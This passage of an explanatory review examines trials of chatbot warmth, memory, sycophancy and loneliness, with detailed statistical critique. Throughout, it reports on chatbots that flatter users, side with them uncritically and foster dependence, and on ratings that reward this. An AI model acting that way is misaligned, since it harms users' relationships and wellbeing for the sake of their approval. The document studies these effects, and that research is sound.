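Separation distress rose while perceived understanding fell, and both trends were steeper for warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a healthy friendship, in which the novelty wears off but understanding deepens. However, the differences in these trends are small. The gap in separation distress between a chatbot at λ = 0.5 and one at −0.5 would grow by less than two points from the first Friday to the fourth. People also still felt better understood by the warm chatbots on average, despite the faster decline.

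The rise in distress also came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. On the earlier Fridays, they responded to the same statement knowing that their next conversation was due on Monday. The jump may therefore reflect the end of the study more than a month of growing attachment. One could also argue that only the last Friday tested attachment properly, because only then did participants face losing the chatbot. In either case, a straight line through the four weekly averages describes the change poorly.

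At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. Their choices provided evidence that did not depend on self-reports. Among participants who had talked to the chatbot over a month, 43.9% accepted, compared with 28.0% of those who had just had their only conversation with it. The first group was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye. Kirk and colleagues describe it as twice as likely, but that is the ratio of the odds, not of the probabilities.

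Saying goodbye is an uncertain sign of affection. Relationship-seeking models as a group did not receive significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. The researchers suspect these people were curious about how it would respond. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at any other level of relationship-seeking.

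At the end of the month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship or emotional support 5.83 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5) than people who had talked to relationship-avoiding models. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.37 points compared with political ones. In the single-exposure trial, neither the chatbot's relationship-seeking behavior nor the conversation topic had a significant effect a month later.

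One conversation may still have an effect despite that null result. The single-exposure trial did not ask about this intention beforehand, so its estimate could not adjust for how keen each person already was. An effect might also have appeared on the day and then faded. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports laboratory experiments in which people who had just shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately, and the researchers warn that the shift may be a recency effect. The comparison also differs from the one in Kirk and colleagues' trials, where everyone talked to an AI and only its manner varied. The researchers who ran the laboratory experiments followed them with a month-long study in collaboration with OpenAI.

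People who had poor social health at the start, with more loneliness or fewer social ties, found the chatbots less engaging than other participants did but expressed more desire for AI companionship afterwards. Researchers can't assign loneliness at random, so this is only an association. But it suggests that someone in Marta's position might give a chatbot middling scores and still come back every evening.

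A person can want a chatbot without being dependent on it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots, in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors found that the evidence fell short of showing true attachment or behavioural addiction. In classic attachment theory, a person stays close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a base for exploring the world and suffers when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues' main question covers only suffering at separation, though their questions about reliance touch on turning to the chatbot in distress. Problematic use would mean losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite harm. A trial that schedules one short conversation a day gives participants little opportunity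 to do any of these.

### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Average liking for the chatbot can fall while average wanting rises, even if no single person shows both changes. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends separately, measuring wanting by separation distress and liking by ratings of likeability and engagement.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
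|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less show what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. This share is less striking given that about 29% would have fit that description by chance if the two trends had been unrelated, since wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%. The observed share is lower because liking and wanting usually moved together. The four profiles add up to 100%, which leaves no category for people whose feelings hardly changed.

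The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be harmed. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk. If 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot and 25.3% of those with a relationship-seeking one fitted the profile, the difference would be 4.3 percentage points and the number needed to harm would be about 23 (1/0.043).

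Kirk and colleagues give the number as 23 in one version of their paper and 20 in another, which changes the underlying difference by less than one percentage point. The number is 11 or 12 when people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations are compared with those who had neither. If 100 million users responded as these participants did, one in 23 would be more than four million people.

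"Harm" here means fitting the profile, and the researchers did not establish that people who fit it were worse off. They used one-sided tests, which can detect an increase in risk but not a decrease. The result for the chatbot's manner would still be significant in an ordinary two-sided test, but the result for emotional conversations alone, with a number needed to harm of 28, would not.

### A better mood but no better health

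Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health.

Relationship-seeking had no discernible benefit for emotional or social health. Compared with relationship-avoiding models, it changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely over four weeks. As in an A/B test, serious harm to one user in a thousand, or about two people in this trial, could go unnoticed in these averages.

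People felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.9 points on average. This advantage shrank over the month. An evaluator who measured only mood at the end of a session would have recorded a benefit that did not show up in the health questionnaires.

Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.09 standard deviations. That difference would put the average person in the emotional group at about the 46th percentile of the political group. The result seems odd, because the emotional group spent the month talking about personal problems, while the political group argued about topics such as the NHS with a chatbot that always took the same side.

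To explain this, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one conversation. Compared with that group, emotional health was 0.16 standard deviations higher after a month of political conversations and practically the same after a month of emotional ones. They conclude that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from something else, rather than suffering direct harm. This conclusion relies on a comparison between trials, and people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. The random comparison shows only that emotional health was better after political conversations than after emotional ones.

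### What memory added

Memory lets a chatbot recall details such as Marta's sister, and companies promote it as a way to make chatbots more personal. In the four-week trial, memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. Yet 83.6% of those whose chatbot had memory recognised that it was personalised, compared with 33.0% of the others.

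One reason may be that warmth created an impression of memory. People rated relationship-seeking models as 8.9 points more personalised, even when the models had no access to earlier conversations. Memory moved participants' view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, compared with 14.5 for relationship-seeking. Memory also raised the impression that AI assistants are conscious by 4.5 points, compared with 11 for relationship-seeking. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking model produced no such shift in beliefs a month later.

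In a newer trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had neither. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did.

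Personalisation did affect how much people told the chatbot and how open they were to its advice, so Akbulut and colleagues do not dismiss it. The effect of repetition is harder to interpret than that of personalisation, because everyone came back for five days and nobody was randomly assigned to stop after one. Neither trial can show what happens when a chatbot can draw on a year of information about someone.

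### Would first-session ratings train the wrong chatbot?

Kirk and colleagues conclude from the shrinking lead that the way chatbots are typically trained would overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking models in the long run. Developers typically use preferences collected in single interactions, when these models are most appealing.

In this trial, the relationship-seeking models were rated more engaging after both the first session and the twentieth, so a developer choosing on engagement alone would have made the same choice at either point. The first-session rating did overstate the lead at the twentieth session by about seven points, which would matter to a developer who also weighed harms. If the developer subtracted six points for the additional sadness at separation, for example, the relationship-seeking models would be 5 points ahead after the first session but 2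 points behind after the twentieth. The six-point penalty is arbitrary, but it shows how a narrower lead can change a decision even when the engagement ranking stays the same.

It is less clear how closely the first session of this trial resembles the data developers use. Participants scored one model after a conversation, whereas developers often have raters choose between two replies, and Smith and colleagues found that these methods can give very different results for the same chatbots. A hired rater who has read thousands of warm replies may no longer feel the excitement of a first session. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from both newcomers and people who have used a chatbot for a year. Training a model on ratings from different weeks would be the direct test, but Kirk and colleagues did not do this.

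The researchers used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.27, near the level that people in the trial found most appealing. This is consistent with short-term preferences shaping chatbots, but companies may also have made them friendlier on purpose.

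Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make the same case more broadly in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They argue that users' ratings immediately reflect comfort and companionship, but not a loss of social skills or resilience. Their paper brings together earlier research and does not test the claim, and they say training is only one of several causes. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build preference datasets that track changes in users' preferences and to use long-term measurements as feedback in training.

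An alternative to a long study is to ask people about their long-term goals in a short test. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a study of whether people prefer different answers when they consider those goals. The results suggest that current models suit immediate preferences better than goals such as self-discovery and independent reasoning. However, this method relies on people knowing in advance what will be good for them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, few participants could have predicted that they would come to like the formal chatbot.

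The choice of model limits how far the trial's figures apply in late 2026. Steering requires access to a model's internal activations, so the researchers had to use an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, which they describe as far smaller than the leading systems of the time. A more capable chatbot might stay interesting for longer, or people might find its warmth more convincing, and either could change the slopes.

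Because participants were paid for daily sessions, the low dropout rate doesn't show that they were attached to the chatbot. One of the weekly tasks was also to discuss with the chatbot whether to continue in the study. The trial doesn't show whether people would have kept using a reserved chatbot long enough to start liking it without pay, a doubt that Kirk and colleagues raise themselves. Marta, for example, might have given up on the formal chatbot after two evenings if she hadn't been paid.

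A developer could answer that question with a longer A/B test on unpaid users. But such tests usually count return visits. If liking and wanting diverge, as they did for some participants here, a month of usage data could show users returning more often to the relationship-seeking model even while they enjoyed it less.

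## Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic chatbot

A chatbot that always takes the user's side may affect how the user gets on with other people, and ratings of the chatbot might not reveal this. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, looked for such an effect in five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. They preregistered all five, publishing their hypotheses and plans for the main analyses before collecting the data. Lujain Ibrahim also led the 2024 paper that called for evaluators to judge interactions as well as outputs.

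The chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o from before the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because language models tend to agree with users even without being told to, the researchers used a second model call to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Two of the studies also included a challenging chatbot, which questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. If Marta asked whether to skip her sister's wedding over a forgotten birthday, the sycophantic chatbot would back her, the neutral one would set out reasons for and against, and the challenging one might ask whether the birthday was a good enough reason.

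### Two verdicts on the same chatbot

In the shortest comparison, 500 people had a brief conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

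In the three-week study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, because uncritical agreement could do the most harm there. The chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions.

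Throughout the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their sessions higher than users of the other two chatbots did. They felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They did not feel significantly more certain of their views than users of the neutral chatbot. Their lead in feeling understood grew over the three weeks, whereas the early lead of the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial shrank.

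The sycophantic chatbot did less well on questions about life outside the chat. On a 7-point scale, its users rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. Both groups still leaned towards friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker among users of the sycophantic chatbot.

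The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. The middle column gives the size of each difference as Cohen's d.

| Outcome outside the chat | d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 | Yes |
| Smaller gap between people and chatbot as sources of advice | 0.19 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
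| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | 0.11 | No (p = 0.08) |

### What a d of 0.20 means

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

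The difference in social satisfaction was 0.19 points, so a d of 0.20 implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average user of the sycophantic chatbot was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect.

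A drop of 0.19 points would result if about one user in five gave a score one point lower and everyone else answered as before. Researchers need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, and this study had about 340.

The choice of standard deviation also affects d. For this outcome, Ibrahim and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the study and divided the 0.19 points by the standard deviation of those averages. Averaging removes some of the week-to-week fluctuation, so dividing by the standard deviation of single answers would have given a smaller d.

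### Why more session ratings would have missed the cost

An evaluator who had only the session ratings would have reached the same conclusion after 12 sessions as after one. More ratings reduce random error, but here they would only have made the evaluator more confident that the sycophantic chatbot was better. Marta could truthfully give her chatbot full marks every evening while finding her friends less satisfying company, because the form covers only the chatbot.

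Reading the conversations would have helped a little more. The researchers analysed the advice and found that the sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused advice, with less consideration for others, than the other two chatbots did. A rater who was asked the right question might have noticed this from a few excerpts. That would have been a good reason to investigate, but the evaluator would still have had to ask users about their friends.

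### How firm the finding is

The researchers registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. They corrected the p-value of 0.022 for comparing the sycophantic group with more than one other group, but not for the number of outcomes they examined. If a study tested ten unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affected none of them, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one p-value of 0.022 or lower. A replication with social satisfaction as its main outcome would therefore be valuable.

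Several other expected harms did not appear. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no less humble about their own knowledge, felt no less understood by other people and spent no less time with them. Their emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of the neutral or challenging groups either. These results make large effects over three weeks unlikely, but the study would usually miss a real effect as small as the −0.08 measured for feeling understood by others.

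The shift in advice-seeking was one of the main outcomes, so the evidence for it is stronger. It emerged early and persisted, which suggests that a one-week study could have found it. The satisfaction figures compare two groups and do not show dissatisfaction growing from week to week. The three weeks of data are therefore better evidence that the effects last than that they accumulate.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. But the gap depends partly on how understood people felt by their friends, so anyone who had a bad week with friends would probably report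 both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction, whatever the chatbot did. The analysis is therefore weak evidence for the explanation.

The satisfaction result also doesn't show whether using a sycophantic chatbot is worse than using none. The neutral chatbot might have made its users slightly more satisfied with other people, for instance by helping them see a friend's point of view, and the sycophantic one might have had no effect.

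The choice of comparison also matters when measuring time spent with others. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group saw more people in person, spent more time socialising and became less lonely. A comparison of two chatbot styles, like an A/B test, would miss any loss of time with others that both styles cause. However, Zhao and colleagues' participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have deliberately sought company.

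Their experiment also provides an extreme example of an outcome that doesn't appear in the conversation. For 84% of participants, productivity was the most frequent use of AI. During the break, some asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. A rater could have read months of their earlier requests for help with spreadsheets and emails and found no reason to lower the chatbot's score.

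### Harm after a single conversation

Sometimes one conversation is enough to detect harm outside the chat. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people on how a chatbot's approval affects someone in a dispute. They asked participants how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing something about themselves.

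In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute posted on a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what the person had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the ratings, on 7-point scales, of people who received approval differed from those of people who received disapproval.

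| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly changed the effects on these two questions. In an exploratory analysis of letters written to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

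The shortest test, reading one reply about an imagined quarrel, produced the largest effect. It lowered willingness to repair the relationship two to three times as much as eight rounds of chat about a real quarrel. People probably hold firmer views about their own conflicts, and in the imagined quarrels the person was plainly at fault. An evaluator who used only the imagined quarrels would have been right about the direction of the effect in the live chats but overestimated its size.

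Participants nevertheless preferred the approving chatbot. In the live chats, they rated its replies about 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. As in the three-week study, people who used the approving chatbot rated it higher but gave worse answers about their relationships, here within one sitting.

The size of the harm is hard to interpret because the study compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the instructions for the live chats. The approving chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The approving chatbot might have lowered willingness to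 repair by 0.10 points while the disapproving one raised it by 0.39, or the same might have happened with those two amounts swapped. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

### Duration or the question asked

In the two sets of experiments, the results depended more on what researchers asked than on how long people had used the chatbot. People rated the sycophantic chatbot favourably after one conversation and after twelve. When researchers asked about relationships, they found signs of harm after one conversation in Cheng and colleagues' work and within three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues'.

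One of the shorter studies by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this reading. After a single conversation about a personal problem, 592 people rated how much effort it would take to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected more effort than those who had used the neutral one (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26). These effects are about as large as those in the three-week study, although they concern expectations of one future conversation rather than satisfaction with past ones.

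Duration still matters because some outcomes take time to happen. A researcher can ask Marta on Tuesday evening whether she is willing to call her sister, but has to wait until she has seen her friends to find out whether she enjoys their company less than before. Waiting doesn't require repeated use of the chatbot, since a study could give people one conversation and question them three weeks later.

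Whether a study finds harm can also depend on what it asks participants. In a study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' study, which used a disapproving chatbot as the comparison, participants did feel more in the right after sycophantic responses. The results are compatible, because Marta could feel surer of her decision without thinking worse of her sister. But the choice of comparison may also explain the difference, since a disapproving chatbot gives users a reason to doubt themselves that a neutral one does not.

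*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) avoided this problem by including a group that made decisions without a chatbot. Its 1,500 participants first indicated which way they were leaning on choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Even a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did not drive them significantly further apart than no chat did.

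A rater who had counted flattering arguments in those transcripts would probably have predicted the opposite. Of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% also expected the chatbot to push people further towards their initial leanings. The researchers think the chatbot gave users enough new information to outweigh its bias. That may be easier with investment decisions than with a quarrel described by only one side, so the result doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues. But it does show that finding sycophantic text can't replace measuring its effect on what people do.

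Participants in that experiment also found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 54.6% who chose sycophancy, because those people were choosing between a sycophantic chatbot, one with all validation removed and one that argued with them. Most users may already get about as much flattery as they like from ordinary chatbots.

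*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Users rated an "objective" version, instructed to put accuracy before agreement, less respectful and less satisfying than the default. They did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%.

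Even so, the emails that people wrote with feedback from the four versions did not differ significantly in quality, and people who discussed policy questions changed their opinions about equally often with each version. Users' approval was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, but the objective version's accuracy made no detectable difference to these outcomes. Each version had only about 50 users per task, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference. Flattery is also unlikely to do much harm in a complaint about the wrong headphones, which was one of the two emails.

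To separate the effect of duration from the effect of the question asked, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one conversation or twelve, then ask both groups about the chatbot and their relationships on the same day. They would also need to track what people did afterwards. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise at the end of the session, and some people who were unwilling then may have apologised later.

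## Loneliness after one conversation, one month and one year

The studies of sycophantic advice differ in length and in what researchers asked, so they can't show the effect of time by itself. Loneliness is a better test because researchers have measured it after fifteen minutes, after several weeks and over a year. Psychologists define loneliness as the distress of having less social connection than one wants, so a person with many friends can still be lonely. Most of the studies use some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks people whether they feel left out, isolated or short of companionship.

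### Relief within fifteen minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had online workers spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot ran on a GPT-3 model and played a talkative companion called Jessie. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Size of the drop (d) |
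|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The chatbot lowered loneliness about as much as another person did. The drop after watching YouTube was not significant (p = 0.064), but with 37 people, that is weak evidence that YouTube doesn't help.

Two larger experiments by the same researchers make the result more convincing. In the first, 1,381 people used one of three GPT-4 chatbots. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant lowered it by 2.1. A chatbot that only converted units, did arithmetic and corrected grammar made no significant difference. The gap between the companion and this limited chatbot was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50).

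In the second experiment, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat, in case the earlier questions had put the subject in their minds. The companion's users still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than the limited chatbot's users (d = 0.40).

Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, found something similar when 801 people shared good news with a partner. People's feelings afterwards depended on how supportively the partner responded, not on whether they believed the partner was human. Over a single conversation, a chatbot that responds well can help about as much as a stranger does.

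### Seven reliefs in a week

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial. One group spent 15 minutes a day talking to a version of Jessie with memory and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group only answered the loneliness questions, once a day. In all, 314 chatbot users and 362 people in the control group completed the week.

On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that. The researchers conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness over a week.

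That conclusion calls for caution because the control group became less lonely too. Their loneliness scores fell by about 1.4 points a day, or 8.5 points from the first day to the seventh, which is more than the drop after one chat. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt cared for because they were asked questions every day. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole decline in its users' loneliness.

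The scores before each chat are the best evidence on whether the relief lasted. The reported coefficients imply that these scores fell by about 1.35 points a day, almost the same rate as in the control group. If the benefit of each chat had carried over to the next day and built up, the scores should have fallen faster than in the control group. The trial therefore resembles seven short tests more than one long one. Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger quotes, describes the paper as evidence of "momentary relief", which fits these numbers.

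### A chatbot or a fellow student

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, measured loneliness once before and once after a two-week trial. They studied 296 first-semester university students, many of whom had just left their friends and family, as Marta had. Each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

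Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the university's own account, reports that students' mood was less negative after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after journalling. As in De Freitas and colleagues' trial, users felt better after a chat but did not become less lonely than the control group in the longer run.

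Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. Li suggests that people also need to give support to feel less lonely. That may be right, but the trial compared a chatbot with a fellow student who might become a friend. About a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details, Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

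*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises two other objections. The human pairs had met briefly face to face before they started texting, and Sam might not have remembered earlier sessions. Li told Hepburn that Sam did have a memory, which answers the second objection. Meeting in person may have given the human pairs an advantage, but it can't explain why Sam did no better than a journal.

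Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. Sam therefore had less loneliness to reduce, though the students who texted each other improved from a similar starting point. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks chatbots might still be useful to more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

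The researchers kept the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the human pairs went on talking, 14% of Sam's users came back, and 3% of the journal group continued. Students were more willing to return to Sam than to the journal, although the two had done equally little for their loneliness.

### Three and four weeks against games or ordinary life

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

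With about 77 people in each group, however, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed an effect as big as the relief from a single chat with Jessie. Their result makes a large effect of Replika unlikely in either direction, but a small one is still quite possible.

The trial also shows why asking users whether a chatbot has helped them is risky. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day). But seeing it as more humanlike was not significantly correlated with their scores on an 18-item social health questionnaire. They may have noticed an improvement that the questionnaire missed, or they may have credited a chatbot they liked with something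 it hadn't done.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report a far larger experiment in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a CESifo working paper. They asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the total number of participants as 12,365.

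The conversations left people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. But they rated the conversations as pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong brooding or reinforce grievances, making a person slightly less inclined to call somebody or go out.

The researchers' plan for the experiment, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out opposing predictions. The conversations might help people sort out their feelings and see more of others, or they might encourage brooding and replace human company. The direction of the result also matches Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which people became less lonely after giving up AI assistants for two weeks.

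The effect may still be small. The plan assumed 8,000 people would finish, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A difference of that size would put the average person in the chatbot group at about the 52nd percentile of the control group for loneliness.

It is also uncertain how much of the harm came from the AI. One group had to talk about their feelings, goals and worries every day, and the other didn't. Writing about the same subjects in a diary for four weeks might have had a similar effect, and the trial had no diary group to rule this out. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, both groups used a chatbot, but emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, which gives some reason to suspect the subject matter.

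### Random assignment and heavy use in the same trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the four-week trial of 981 ChatGPT users that Phang and colleagues also analysed. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare these versions but can't show whether using any of them is better than not using ChatGPT.

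In the paper's first version, from March 2025, people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text. People who were given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The largest of these differences was 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

Even those small differences are doubtful, because the analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which depended partly on the version they were assigned. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2. People who spend six minutes a day on text may be unusually keen, while six minutes is typical for the expressive voice. Comparing these two groups undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. A revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended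 Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

In both versions, people who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Phang and colleagues likewise found that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. But people chose for themselves whether to go beyond the required five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Random assignment therefore can't be used to determine what effect the extra minutes had.

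### Which came first

Chatbots may make people lonely, or lonely people may turn to chatbots, a possibility researchers call reverse causation. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes such a survey, conducted online with nearly 3,300 people. Those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life often felt lonelier than those who didn't, which is consistent with either explanation.

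Fang and colleagues went further by accounting for how lonely people were at the start, so their result can't be due simply to heavy users having been lonelier from the first day. But someone who grew lonelier in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer as a result, and would look the same in the data as someone ChatGPT had made lonelier.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) used repeated surveys over a year to study whether using chatbots for companionship predicted later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicted later use. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of the four surveys, and 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how often people had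 used chatbots for company, social conversation or advice on life decisions over the previous four months. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

In simplified form, the analysis fits an equation such as

loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January + error.

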